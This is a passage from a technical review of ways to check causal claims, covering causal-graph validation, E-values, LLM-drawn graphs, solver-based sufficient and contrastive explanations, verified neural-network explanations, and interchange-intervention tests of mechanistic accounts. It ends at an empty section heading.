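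On 100 simulated datasets, an algorithm often contradicted itself even though all its assumptions held. When it contradicted itself more, its graph tended to have more errors (a correlation of 0.52 after controlling for the number of arrows in the true graph). Faller and colleagues also used the contradictions to choose between two settings of the algorithm, and picked the worse setting for 28% of the datasets. The check is therefore informative but far from decisive, and they offer no threshold for how much contradiction is too much.

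An algorithm can also pass the check if its output is too vague to be contradicted. Faller and colleagues describe one that puts the variables in an arbitrary order, draws every arrow that order allows and adds a hidden confounder to every pair. Its graphs never conflict because none of them implies anything definite about an effect. The check also tests the algorithm rather than one particular graph, since an algorithm may get the full graph right and still get a subset of the variables wrong.

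*Cross-validating causal discovery via Leave-One-Variable-Out* (Schkoda and Faller, 2024) tests a causal discovery algorithm by predicting how two variables are related when the algorithm has never been given both together. For example, one can run the algorithm once without glucose and once without weight. The two resulting graphs often make it possible to predict how weight and glucose are related, and this prediction can be compared with the data. In simulations, algorithms with better predictions also tended to produce more accurate graphs.

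Experts can also contradict themselves. In *Evaluating bivariate causal statements based on mutual compatibility*, Jahn and Janzing (2026) take a list of answers about pairs of variables and count the fewest changes that would make it consistent. If a physician says that weight affects insulin resistance and insulin resistance affects glucose, but that weight has no effect on glucose, at least one answer has to change, unless two effects cancel out. In simulations, the count was close to the number of errors they had introduced, except in large or dense graphs, where it was too high.

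One of their rules seems too strict. In the chain from weight to glucose, weight affects both resistance and glucose, so the rule requires the physician to report confounding between resistance and glucose, even though there is none because weight affects glucose only through resistance. A physician who fails this check should therefore find out which rule the answers broke. Jahn and Janzing stress that passing has limits too. A physician who got every arrow backwards would still have no loops or missing steps.

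### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

None of these tests can show that the graph includes every important confounder. *Lost without a cause*, a commentary by public-health researchers, concedes that nobody can draw a perfect graph and recommends sensitivity analysis, which estimates how wrong the graph would have to be to change the conclusion.

Suppose that patients who get little care die twice as often as patients who get a lot, after adjustment for everything in the records. The risk ratio is 2. Could frailty, which nobody recorded, explain all of it? Let a be how many times more common frailty is among the patients who get little care, and b how many times frailty multiplies the risk of death. The largest risk ratio that frailty could produce by itself is

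a × b / (a + b − 1)

The E-value is the strength at which a and b are equal and this maximum just reaches the observed risk ratio. Writing E for both, we have

E² / (2E − 1) = 2, so E² − 4E + 2 = 0, and E = 2 + √2 ≈ 3.4

For any risk ratio RR above 1, the same steps give E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

Frailty would thus have to be 3.4 times as common among the patients who get little care and also multiply the risk of death by 3.4. Either number can be lower if the other is higher. For example, if frailty is only 2.5 times as common, it has to multiply the risk by 6. When the two are equal, 3.4 is the minimum, and it suffices only if every patient who gets little care is frail, compared with 29% of the others. If 50% and 15% were frail instead, frailty that multiplies the risk of death by 3.4 would produce a risk ratio of only about 1.6.

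Sampling error also matters. If the lower limit of the 95% interval for the risk ratio is 1.2, putting 1.2 into the formula gives about 1.7, so a much weaker confounder could make the result compatible with no effect.

To decide whether 3.4 is a lot, somebody has to name the likely hidden confounders and judge whether any of them could be that strong among patients who are alike in everything recorded. A geriatrician may know how much frailty raises the risk of death, but someone else may have to judge how much more common frailty is among patients who get little care, because that depends on how this hospital allocates its care. Several confounders that are each too weak could also be strong enough in combination.

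The E-value deals only with confounding. It would not have prevented the mistake about asthma, because the care that made asthma look protective was a mediator.

A negative control, an effect that should be zero, can sometimes expose hidden confounding directly. A famous example comes from the Coronary Drug Project, an American trial of heart drugs. Taking a placebo regularly should not prevent deaths, yet among patients on the placebo, the death rate was 13.1 percentage points lower for those who took it regularly than for the rest. In 1980, adjusting for the recorded differences between the two groups reduced the gap only to 9.4 points, and the problem looked intractable. Decades later, a better choice of confounders and better statistical methods reduced it to 2.5 points.

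Since the right answer is almost certainly zero, the trial can also be used to compare ways of drawing graphs, as Debertin, Jurado Vélez and colleagues do in *Synthesizing Subject-matter Expertise for Variable Selection in Causal Effect Estimation* (2024). In *Can algorithms replace expert knowledge for causal inference?* (2024), Gururaghavendran and Murray report that novices using discovery algorithms could partly reproduce the experts' findings, but that the experts' graphs gave the best estimate. This is only one case, and epidemiologists have studied it for decades.

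### Language models as a source of graphs

Experts are expensive, and a language model can draw a causal graph in seconds. In *Can Contemporary Large Language Models Provide the Domain Knowledge Needed*, Aziz and Brookhart (2025) had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, draw 15 graphs for a hypothetical study of whether statins, which lower cholesterol, prevent cardiovascular disease. They then checked the graphs for seven risk factors that doctors use to predict the disease.

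All 15 graphs left out race, and six left out cholesterol. Leaving out cholesterol is hard to excuse, since high cholesterol is both a main reason for prescribing statins and a cause of the disease. Seven graphs included every risk factor except race. One graph contained a loop, with statins affecting cholesterol and cholesterol affecting statins. Both arrows are reasonable, but the graph needed separate variables for cholesterol before and after treatment. In the three runs where the prompt included a worked example, 6 of the 31 sources the model cited did not exist.

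These error rates are for models from 2024, and current ones are far more capable. The study's method also has weaknesses that would remain with any model. Its checklist comes from a score that predicts disease, and a good predictor need not be a confounder. The study also counted missing variables but not wrong arrows, so a graph could have done well with many of its arrows reversed.

Jahn and Janzing asked several language models to estimate the effects between five variables, including income per person, women's schooling and child mortality, for 179 countries. They scored each language model by how plausible a causal model its combined answers implied. Some language models scored no better than random numbers. One of Google's small Gemma models scored highest, which may reflect the scoring method as much as the language models' abilities.

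Both studies chose subjects that people have written a lot about. Aziz and Brookhart picked statins for that reason and warn that results may be worse for treatments with less literature. A language model can draw a correct graph of statins by repeating its training data, which would tell us little about its graph for a new treatment or for one bank's customers. A fairer test would use causal relationships that researchers established only after the model's training ended. If a language model and a physician both learned an arrow from the same textbooks, their agreement is not independent evidence for it.

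Recall is no drawback for well-known facts, as long as somebody checks the sources. But the facts that decide a case are often local, like the hospitals' habit of sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and they may not be written down anywhere. Aziz and Brookhart suggest using language models for brainstorming. The experts in the workshop on online consultations forgot to list the patient's gender, which a language model might well have included.

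## Proofs that certain inputs produced a decision

We can prove some causal claims about a model because its code fully determines its decisions. In contrast, the best support we can have for a causal graph of pneumonia or household savings is that tests have not refuted it.

### Sufficient and contrastive sets

Suppose a bank uses this rule:

approve = high income AND (clean record OR guarantor)

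One applicant has a high income, a clean record (no past default) and a guarantor, and the bank approves her loan.

A set of inputs is sufficient for a decision if fixing them guarantees it, whatever values the other inputs take. High income and a clean record are sufficient here, because with both in place the guarantor makes no difference. High income and a guarantor are also sufficient. All three together are sufficient too, but one of them is superfluous, and no single input is enough. The applicant therefore has two minimal sufficient sets, which logicians call abductive explanations. Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, defines a sufficient set S by the condition

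for every possible input x: if x matches this case on all features in S, the model gives x the same decision

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of inputs that we could change, leaving the rest alone, to get a different decision. The applicant also has two of these. One is her income, and the other is her record and her guarantor together, since the bank would refuse her if she had a past default and no guarantor. A contrastive explanation names the inputs to change but not their new values, so it is less specific than most counterfactual explanations.

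The two kinds of set determine each other. A sufficient set must include at least one input from every contrastive set, because otherwise we could reverse the decision by changing a contrastive set while keeping the sufficient set fixed. The minimal sufficient sets are exactly the selections that meet this condition and would fail it if any input were dropped. From {income} and {record, guarantor}, we must take income and one of the other two, which gives the two sufficient sets above. The same procedure turns the sufficient sets back into the contrastive ones.

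This duality makes a minimal sufficient set causal. A set that is only sufficient can include irrelevant facts, such as the tenancy of an applicant whose debts were enough for a refusal. But every input in a minimal sufficient set belongs to some contrastive set, so changing it, perhaps along with others, would have helped to reverse the decision.

### Is the guarantor a cause?

The bank still approves the loan if we remove only the guarantor or spoil only the record. Under the simplest test, a factor is a cause only if the outcome would have been different without it. Neither the guarantor nor the record passes this test, although the applicant needed at least one of them.

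To deal with such examples, the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual cause, meaning what caused a particular outcome in a particular case. Their original 2001 version lets us change other facts before testing whether the guarantor made a difference. If the applicant had defaulted in the past, the decision would have depended on the guarantor, so the guarantor is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the clean record.

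The original version counts too many things as causes. Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant has either a clean record or a guarantor who has signed a form. This applicant's guarantor never signed, so she gets the loan on her clean record alone. But if she had a past default and the guarantor had signed, approval would depend on the guarantor, so the original version counts the unsigned guarantor as a cause. The 2005 version also requires the approval to survive, with the guarantor in place, if we make only some of these changes. With a past default and no signature, the bank would refuse the loan, so the 2005 version does not count the unsigned guarantor as a cause.

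Halpern's modified definition of a cause, from 2015, allows fewer imagined changes. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, state its three conditions. The proposed cause and the outcome must both have occurred. Changing the cause, perhaps while holding some other variables at the values they actually had, must change the outcome. No smaller part of the cause may do the same. Since the applicant's record really was clean, the guarantor is not a cause by itself, but the record and the guarantor together are.

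| Definition | Guarantor who signed | Guarantor who never signed |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the guarantor alone | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Original (2001) | Cause | Cause |
| Updated (2005) | Cause | Not a cause |
| Modified (2015) | Part of a cause | Not a cause |

Kelly and Chockler, like Halpern, call part of a cause a cause, which hides most of the disagreement about the signed guarantor. They also prove that actual causes under the modified definition are the same as contrastive explanations when the inputs act directly on the output. A bank could avoid the dispute by reporting the contrastive sets, because "If you had lacked both a clean record and a guarantor, we would have refused you" is true under every version of the definition.

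*Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly, 2025) grades each cause by its degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other inputs that we must change before that cause becomes decisive. Income gets 1, and the record and the guarantor get ½ each. An earlier benchmark for explanation tools treated neither side of "true or true" as relevant, but Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues argue, I think rightly, that both are.

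### How a solver proves that nothing else matters

For a real model, nobody can check sufficiency by inspection. Researchers instead translate the model into logical constraints and give them to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying all the constraints at once. To test whether income and record are sufficient, the constraints are:

- approve = high income AND (clean record OR guarantor)
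- the income is high
- the record is clean
- the bank does not approve

The first three imply an approval and the fourth rules it out, so no solution exists. The solver has therefore proved that the bank refuses nobody with a high income and a clean record. A solution would have been a counterexample that anyone could enter into the software.

To find a minimal set, the solver starts with every input fixed and releases them one at a time.

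| Input released | Inputs still fixed | Can the bank refuse? | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Record, guarantor | Yes, if income is low | Fix income again |
| Guarantor | Income, record | No | Leave the guarantor free |
| Record | Income | Yes, with a default and no guarantor | Fix the record again |

The result is {income, record}. Releasing the record before the guarantor would have given {income, guarantor}. A bank could therefore keep an awkward input out of its explanations by releasing it first, whenever some sufficient set excludes it. Solvers can list all the minimal sets to prevent this, but a large model may have an enormous number of them.

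Such proofs can contradict feature attributions. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) gives an example with three inputs in which the output is ½ whenever the first input is 1. Only the first input is then relevant, but in one such case its Shapley value is 0, while the two irrelevant inputs score −0.0625 and −0.25. Marques-Silva considers these scores misleading. They correctly divide the difference from the average output among the inputs, but they don't show which input fixed the output at ½.

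A basic sufficient set fixes each input at its exact value, so an explanation that cites an income of 62,000 and a clean record doesn't guarantee the same decision at 63,000. Marques-Silva describes "inflated" explanations, which widen each value to a range that still guarantees the decision, such as any income above 60,000. A credit analyst can compare that range with the bank's lending policy.

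Solvers also consider combinations of inputs that could never occur. Suppose the bank registers a guarantor only after confirming that the applicant's income is high. No real record then combines a guarantor with a low income, so the guarantor alone is sufficient for the decision, and income is superfluous in {income, guarantor}. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* shows that ignoring such links between features can produce a very large number of redundant explanations. Adding the link as a constraint gives shorter explanations, but the proof then depends on the bank's clerks following the rule. If a clerk registers a guarantor for a low earner, the constraint is false, and the solver cannot detect this.

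### The cost of larger models

A single counterexample refutes a claim that certain inputs suffice for a decision, and checking that counterexample takes one run of the model. Confirming the claim requires ruling out every counterexample, which takes exponential time in the worst case with every known method. Kelly and Chockler prove that the decision problems for both sufficient and contrastive explanations are co-NP-complete, meaning they are among the hardest problems whose counterexamples can be checked quickly.

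The difficulty of finding an explanation depends on the type of model and on how small the explanation has to be. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) reports that finding a minimal sufficient set for a decision tree is quick, but finding the one with the fewest inputs is NP-hard. For neural networks, even the smallest contrastive set is NP-hard to find, and the smallest sufficient set is harder still, because each candidate requires a separate search for counterexamples. Random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, are also hard to explain in theory, but Marques-Silva reports that solvers can explain fairly complex ones in practice.

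Monotonic models, in which raising an input never lowers the prediction, are a fortunate exception. The loan rule is monotonic if we count a clean record and a guarantor as 1 and their absence as 0. To check whether some inputs can vary without changing the decision, we need only run the model with all of them at their lowest values and again with all of them at their highest. If the two decisions agree, every combination in between gives the same decision. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) sets out the procedure, which releases one input at a time and fixes it again if the two runs disagree. A model with 46 inputs would need about 92 runs, and nobody has to see the code. But someone must establish that the model is monotonic, and the certificate should state that assumption.

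Proving which inputs produced a decision just by running the model can be impractical when nothing is known about the model's structure. *The Query Complexity of Certification* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) considers models with yes-or-no inputs where every decision has a sufficient set of at most k inputs. If the model is monotonic, a classic algorithm finds such a set with one run per input. If the model can be any function, the number of runs needed grows at least in proportion to 2 to the power k. With k = 30, that is on the order of a billion runs.

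One response is to accept a guarantee that holds only with high probability. If half of all applicants have clean records and half have guarantors, independently of each other, then three quarters of those with high incomes get a loan, so high income is 75% sufficient. This makes explanations shorter but no easier to compute. For an applicant with a high income, a guarantor and a past default, holding only her income fixed gives a 75% chance of approval, while holding her default fixed as well lowers it to 50%. Because adding facts can weaken an explanation, releasing one input at a time no longer works. Bassan and colleagues note that finding a minimal set of this kind is NP-hard even for decision trees.

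The percentage also depends on who applies, so stating it makes a claim about the bank's applicants as well as the software. If 80% of applicants had clean records and only 10% had guarantors, high income would be 82% sufficient under the same rule.

### Verified explanations of neural networks

For neural networks, proving sufficiency over all possible inputs is still mostly infeasible. Marques-Silva dates the first experiments to 2019 and sees no observable improvement since. Researchers have turned to a weaker guarantee, which holds only while the free inputs stay within a limited distance of their actual values. *FAME* (2026) defines such an explanation as a set of inputs that, when fixed, leaves no counterexample in a chosen region around the case. For an image whose pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a bound of 0.25 lets every free pixel become lighter or darker by up to a quarter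 of the full range.

A verifier proves this by calculating bounds on the network's output over the entire region. Here is a tiny example with one unit of the usual kind, which passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and suppose the winning class leads its rival by

lead = 0.5 + max(0, x) − x

The decision is safe if the lead is always positive. A crude calculation bounds each part separately. The middle term is at least 0 and the last is at least −1, so the lead is at least −0.5. Because this bound is negative, it doesn't prove the decision safe. The verifier then splits the region into two cases. If x is positive or zero, the last two terms cancel and the lead is 0.5. If x is negative, the middle term is 0 and the lead is more than 0.5. The lead is positive in both cases, which proves the decision safe for every x in the region without testing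 individual values.

Each split can double the number of cases, so splitting on twenty units can produce about a million. In the worst case, a network with 230,000 units produces far too many to check. Verifiers therefore stop after a time limit and report the result as undecided.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* reports that, with a limit of 60 seconds per query, the standard method took between 45 minutes and 7 hours per image on the two larger networks tested and found no counterexamples. The method included every pixel it could not decide about in the explanation. The explanations were sufficient, but nothing showed that any particular pixel in them was needed.

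The paper's remedy is to keep undecided inputs in a separate category and let them vary during later queries. In an example with nine inputs from a breast cancer dataset, the verifier proves that inputs 1 to 5 can vary without changing the decision and finds a counterexample when input 6 varies too. It runs out of time on input 7. The standard method fixes input 7 from then on, finds that input 8 can vary without changing the decision, and runs out of time again on input 9. The new method lets input 7 keep varying and finds counterexamples for both 8 and 9. Its explanation has four inputs instead of three, but three of the four come with a counterexample.

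This is an improvement, but the counterexample for input 8 may depend on input 7 changing as well. It therefore does not show that changing input 8 could reverse the decision while input 7 stays fixed.

| Network and images | Largest change per free input | Inputs in explanation | With a counterexample | Undecided | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,600 units, handwritten digits | 0.25 | 255 | 160 | 94 | 10 minutes |
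| 24,600 units, colour photographs | 8/255 | 462 | 210 | 252 | 19 minutes |
| 230,000 units, handwritten digits | 0.25 | 457 | 207 | 249 | 74 minutes |
| 230,000 units, colour photographs | 16/255 | 733 | 467 | 266 | 109 minutes |

The figures are averages over ten images for the smaller network and only three for the larger one. The explanations for the larger network cover 58% of the 784 pixels in a digit image. Both networks were trained with methods meant to make them provably robust, and an ordinary network of the same size may well be harder to verify.

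*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) makes the task easier by considering only one alternative decision. Confusing a stop sign with a "60 kph" sign is much worse than confusing it with "no passing", so a user can ask about the speed limit alone. The software ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect that particular confusion. It finds the largest group at the top of the ranking that can vary within the bound without the speed limit scoring higher than the stop sign. Each query halves the range of possible group sizes, so about ten are enough for 784 pixels.

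The guarantee covers only the dangerous mistake, so the network might still read the altered sign as "no passing". A viewer could also easily misread the highlighting, which marks the pixels that can change without causing that mistake, the opposite of its usual meaning.

Most of these guarantees cover only the predicted class, so the network's confidence could fall from 99% to 51% without violating them. That drop would matter to a physician deciding whether to order another test. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) extends sufficient sets to cover confidence as well, for models built from many decision trees.

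### Causal explanations from outside the network

Kelly and Chockler use a different approach that works on image classifiers without access to their internals. Their causal model has one variable for each pixel, recording whether it is visible or masked, and one for whether the network still gives the original label. A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of pixels that keeps the label when everything else is masked. A necessary explanation is a minimal set that changes the label when it is masked, and a complete explanation is a set that meets both conditions.

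Requiring only that an explanation keep the original label can be a very weak test. One network identified a picture of a washbasin with 0.6 confidence, and it gave a small patch of the picture the same label with only 0.04 confidence. Kelly and Chockler therefore add a threshold δ and require the explanation's confidence to be at least δ times the original. With δ = 0.5, the washbasin patch would need a confidence of at least 0.3.

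They also look for explanations with exactly the original confidence. The complete explanation for the washbasin had a confidence of about 0.76, higher than the whole picture's 0.6, and masking it changed the label to "toilet seat". To bring the confidence down to 0.6, the software had to add pixels until the explanation covered 82% of the picture. A viewer can learn very little about what mattered from an explanation that large.

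The software ranks the pixels by an estimate of their responsibility. It then reveals them in that order on a blank image while masking them in the original, until the network gives the revealed image the right label with enough confidence and no longer gives it to the masked one. For images of about 50,000 pixels, this takes about 6 seconds per image on two of the three networks tested and 16 seconds on the third.

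The method relies on approximation rather than proof in two places. The ranking is an estimate and the search is greedy, so a smaller explanation may exist. More importantly, the experiments replaced masked pixels with a single value, zero. Kelly and Chockler prove that their explanations are equivalent to abductive ones if the label stays the same whatever values the other pixels take, but the software does not test this condition. In one of their examples, a set of pixels was sufficient for "ladybird", but revealing a few more pixels of the same photograph changed the label to a newt, which the definition of an abductive explanation rules out.

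The result of Blanc and colleagues suggests that no method that only runs the network would do much better without further assumptions. Anyone can easily check what the software does establish by running the network on the two masked images and comparing the labels. A certificate should describe this as experimental evidence.

### Proving the explainer correct

A proof may be wrong if the program that produced it has a bug. In *About the paper "Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers"*, the developers of PyXAI, a package that computes logic-based explanations, confirm that it gave incorrect explanations for some random forests because it mishandled ties between trees voting yes and trees voting no. Suppose a forest of four trees counts a tie as a no, but the explainer counts it as a yes. The explainer will then accept a set of inputs as enough for a yes when it guarantees only two yes votes,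 and the forest may still decide no.

In *Certified Logic-Based Explainable AI*, presented in 2023, Hurault and Marques-Silva proved that the algorithms for explaining monotonic classifiers are correct. They used Coq, a proof assistant that mechanically checks every step of a mathematical proof. They then extracted working code from the proofs, so nobody had to rewrite the algorithms by hand and risk introducing a mistake. They also extended the result to a larger family called stable classifiers.

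Monotonic classifiers were a natural place to start because the algorithm for computing explanations is short and treats the model as a black box. A corresponding proof for a neural network would also have to cover the verifier, including all its bounds and splits. *Certified Enumeration of AI Explanations* (Contet, Defourné and Hurault, 2025) moved from computing one explanation to listing multiple explanations, but still for monotonic classifiers.

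An alternative is to check each answer instead of the program. Marques-Silva points out that researchers in automated reasoning have long certified solvers' answers. This may be more practical for a bank, because a small independent checker can confirm a proof without anybody having to trust the solver that found it. Either way, someone still has to check that the logical constraints describe the model the bank actually runs. In the PyXAI case, the mistake was that the explainer and the forest followed different rules.

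### What an expert can do with a proof

A credit analyst can use the two sufficient sets for the loan to check the rule against the bank's policy. If the policy requires a steady job, the analyst can see at once that the rule leaves out this requirement, and the proof shows that there are no exceptions, even for unusual applicants. The proof does not show whether people with guarantors repay their loans.

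Radiologists get less from these proofs. Suppose a verifier proves that 457 pixels guarantee a network's diagnosis as long as the other pixels change by no more than a quarter of their range. A radiologist can tell that something is wrong if most of the 457 lie outside the lungs, but has nothing to confirm or deny if they are scattered across the chest. Kelly and Chockler explicitly do not claim that their explanations are more interpretable than others, though some are readable. For example, one network needed the muzzle to tell a colobus monkey from a guenon, and a zoologist could assess that.

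The region may also exclude the image that matters to a radiologist, who wants to know what the network would have predicted for the same patient without the fluid. Removing the fluid would change a whole area of the X-ray, possibly by much more than the bound allows. Most images inside the region are the original with faint speckles added, which no patient's lungs would produce. Enlarging the region would include more realistic changes, but it would also make the proof harder and leave more pixels undecided.

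Experts therefore contribute mostly before the proof, by supplying information that the solver uses without checking. A radiologist can say which changes the region should include and which wrong diagnosis would be most dangerous, and a loan processor can say which combinations of inputs never occur.

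## Testing a causal account by intervening on the model

A proof that certain pixels guarantee a diagnosis gives a radiologist little to judge, because it leaves out how the network gets from one to the other. Some researchers therefore start with a readable account of the steps in between and test it by changing the network's internal state partway through a calculation.

### Swapping one step of a calculation

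The Stanford AI Lab explains the method with a neural network that correctly adds three numbers. One account is that the network adds the first two numbers, then adds the third to their sum. The sum of the first two is an inner variable in this account, so if the account is right, some group of hidden units should hold it.

An interchange intervention copies the value of an inner variable from one run into another. According to the account, the inner variable is the sum of the first two numbers, and the output is that sum plus the third number. The inner variable is therefore 9 for the input (4, 5, 6) and 3 for (1, 2, 3). If we run (1, 2, 3) with the inner variable set to 9, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6. To test this on the network, we copy the activations of the chosen units from its run on (4, 5, 6) into its run on (1, 2, 3) and let the remaining layers finish. An output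 of 12 is evidence that these units hold the sum of the first two numbers.

A result of 12 is weak evidence, though, because two rival accounts also predict it. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 more than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so replacing any two numbers in (1, 2, 3) with their counterparts adds 6 to the sum. Swapping into (1, 3, 5), as the Stanford AI Lab does, is a better test.

| What the units hold | Swap from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3) | Swap from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 3, 5) |
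|---|---|---|
| First + second | 9 + 3 = 12 | 9 + 5 = 14 |
| First + third | 10 + 2 = 12 | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| Second + third | 11 + 1 = 12 | 11 + 1 = 12 |

A related test, causal scrubbing, checks that the output stays the same when it should. The first two numbers of (2, 1, 9) add up to 3, as do those of (1, 2, 3), so copying the units' activations from the run on (2, 1, 9) into the run on (1, 2, 3) should still give 6.

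If the network and the account agree for every pair of inputs, the account is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a smaller causal model whose variables and interventions correspond to the network's. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an account either meets this definition or does not. In practice, researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the account predicts. A network that adds the last two numbers first would always get the total right, but it would fail many of the swaps for our account.

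Causal accounts of large networks normally succeed only in part. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, the part of a network that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour typically explains 60–80% of the variance in it. A certificate should therefore state how accurate the causal account is and how the testers chose the swaps.

### Flexible alignments fit almost any account

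Large networks rarely store a variable in a few dedicated units. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, which converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. They swap one or more of these coordinates and convert the result back. A method called distributed alignment search trains the map so that the swaps produce the outputs the account predicts.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a model whose task is to decide whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces both match or both differ. The obvious causal account has two inner variables, one for whether the shapes match and one for whether the faces do. Researchers could not find these variables in any set of individual units, but they found them after rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer.

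Training may fit the map to the account regardless of what the network does. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, that every output is reachable from every layer, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's steps.

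If a layer's activations still determine the whole input, a flexible enough map can compute the account's inner variable itself and then select whatever activations lead to the required output. The account would then describe the map correctly but could be entirely wrong about the network.

Sutter and colleagues also show this in experiments. They gave language models sentences in which one of two named people hands something to the other, and asked for the recipient's name. The account had one inner variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible map, the interchange intervention accuracy was 100% even for untrained models with random weights. Those models could not do the task, so they had no method for an account to describe. On the shapes-and-faces task, the accuracy for an untrained network was over 80%.

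*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts the theorem and agrees that the network implements every such algorithm in a minimal sense, but denies that all of them explain what the network does. A good explanation should also predict the network's behaviour on new kinds of input. For example, if a model checks whether a price lies between two numbers, an account of how it does so should still hold when the price is in Turkish lira.

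The results on names support this reply. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on some names and tested it on others, its accuracy was low, so it had not captured a general method. An auditor can use the same test, but someone has to decide how different the test inputs should be from the training inputs, because the maps did work on new sentences with names used in training.

Another remedy is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. In the experiment with names, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the model learned the task, which we would expect if the maps were detecting something real. But Sutter and colleagues admit they cannot turn this intuition into a formal argument.

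### Spurious variables with simple maps

Simple maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a map can join two unrelated directions in a layer's activations. Moving along one direction changes the output, while the other only reflects a property of the input. Joining them makes it look as if the property controlled the output.

They demonstrated this with a rule that no competent model of English would follow, in which male subjects take "is" and female subjects take "are". The map they trained on a small language model was a rotation followed by a linear transformation of only two coordinates. With this map, swapping the supposed variable between sentences about men and women shifted the model's preference between singular and plural verbs.

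The same thing happened with an account that researchers had taken seriously. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. If Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, has an internal variable for carrying, replacing its value with the value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. A map of the same kind reliably produced such changes. Sutter and colleagues then deleted the two directions that the map used. The model still got 98.8% of additions right, compared with 99.1% before, so its addition hardly depended on them.

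The deletion test provides strong but not conclusive evidence, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists the underlying mistake among the common gaps between claims and evidence: an intervention may produce a behaviour that the model normally produces in another way. A certificate for an inner variable should therefore report the results of both deleting and swapping the variable.

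Researchers disagree about whether such a variable is an illusion. Some argue that an account is good enough if it lets people predict and control the model. The carrying variable gives control over the answer, but it doesn't explain why the model originally answered 91, as a causal explanation of that answer must.

### Do SHAP scores predict the effect of an intervention?

A sparse autoencoder learns a model's internal features without starting from a causal account. It is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given input. People can often name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Intervening on tens of thousands of features takes many runs of the model, so it would be convenient if attribution scores could predict the results.

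Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested this on GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, using 32,768 learned features. They trained two classifiers to tell from the features whether a sentence from a film review was positive, and computed SHAP scores for the classifiers. They then increased 116 of the features in the language model, one at a time, and measured how much each change shifted the model's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word.

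The size of a feature's score correlated with the size of its measured effect at 0.26 for one classifier and 0.28 for the other. For the direction of the effect, the correlations were −0.05 and −0.16, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. Scores from SHAP and two other attribution methods correlated much more strongly with one another, at 0.42 to 0.80. Similar scores from several methods are therefore not independent evidence of what a feature does.

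The poor result for direction partly reflects how the scores were averaged. For the linear classifier, a feature's average score is its weight times the difference between its average in 2,000 test sentences and its average in 100 background sentences. Both sets come from the same collection of reviews, so the size and sign of the difference are mostly due to chance. The weight alone had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effect. Scores for single sentences avoid this problem, but their correlation with the direction was still only between 0.09 and 0.14.

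The comparison is also mismatched, because the scores explain a classifier while the interventions change the language model underneath it. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design because people use such scores to draw conclusions about the language model. But a score could describe the classifier correctly and still fail the test.

In another experiment they edited the sentences themselves, so they knew what had changed. When they added a clause expressing an opinion to a neutral sentence, the scores identified the affected features fairly well (0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When they deleted the one word that carried the opinion, the result was 0.52, close to chance. If this holds more widely, the scores would be least useful when the reason for a decision is that something is missing, such as a guarantor.

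### Several accounts of one small network

Even when every intervention has the predicted effect, other causal accounts may pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are many ways to compute this. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and output 1 if either is true.

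The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to search exhaustively. They tried two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to place them in the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, some for each algorithm. They also searched for parts of the network that perform the whole task on their own. They found 85, which had an average of more than 500 consistent readings each as a circuit of logic gates.

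Of the many such networks trained, fewer than 2% had exactly one valid placement. The median number rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of accounts, but rarely to one.

Nobody can search a large network this way, and Méloux and colleagues concede that the problem might be milder there. But they found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

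Méloux and colleagues discuss whether a unique account is necessary. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions, and they use whichever is convenient. Méloux and colleagues also consider stricter criteria, such as preferring the simplest account, but in their experiments simplicity did not narrow the candidates to one.

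For a certificate, it is enough that the remaining causal accounts predict the same result for every intervention its users care about. If their predictions differ for an intervention, someone can run it and see which accounts were wrong.

### Testing only where the candidates disagree

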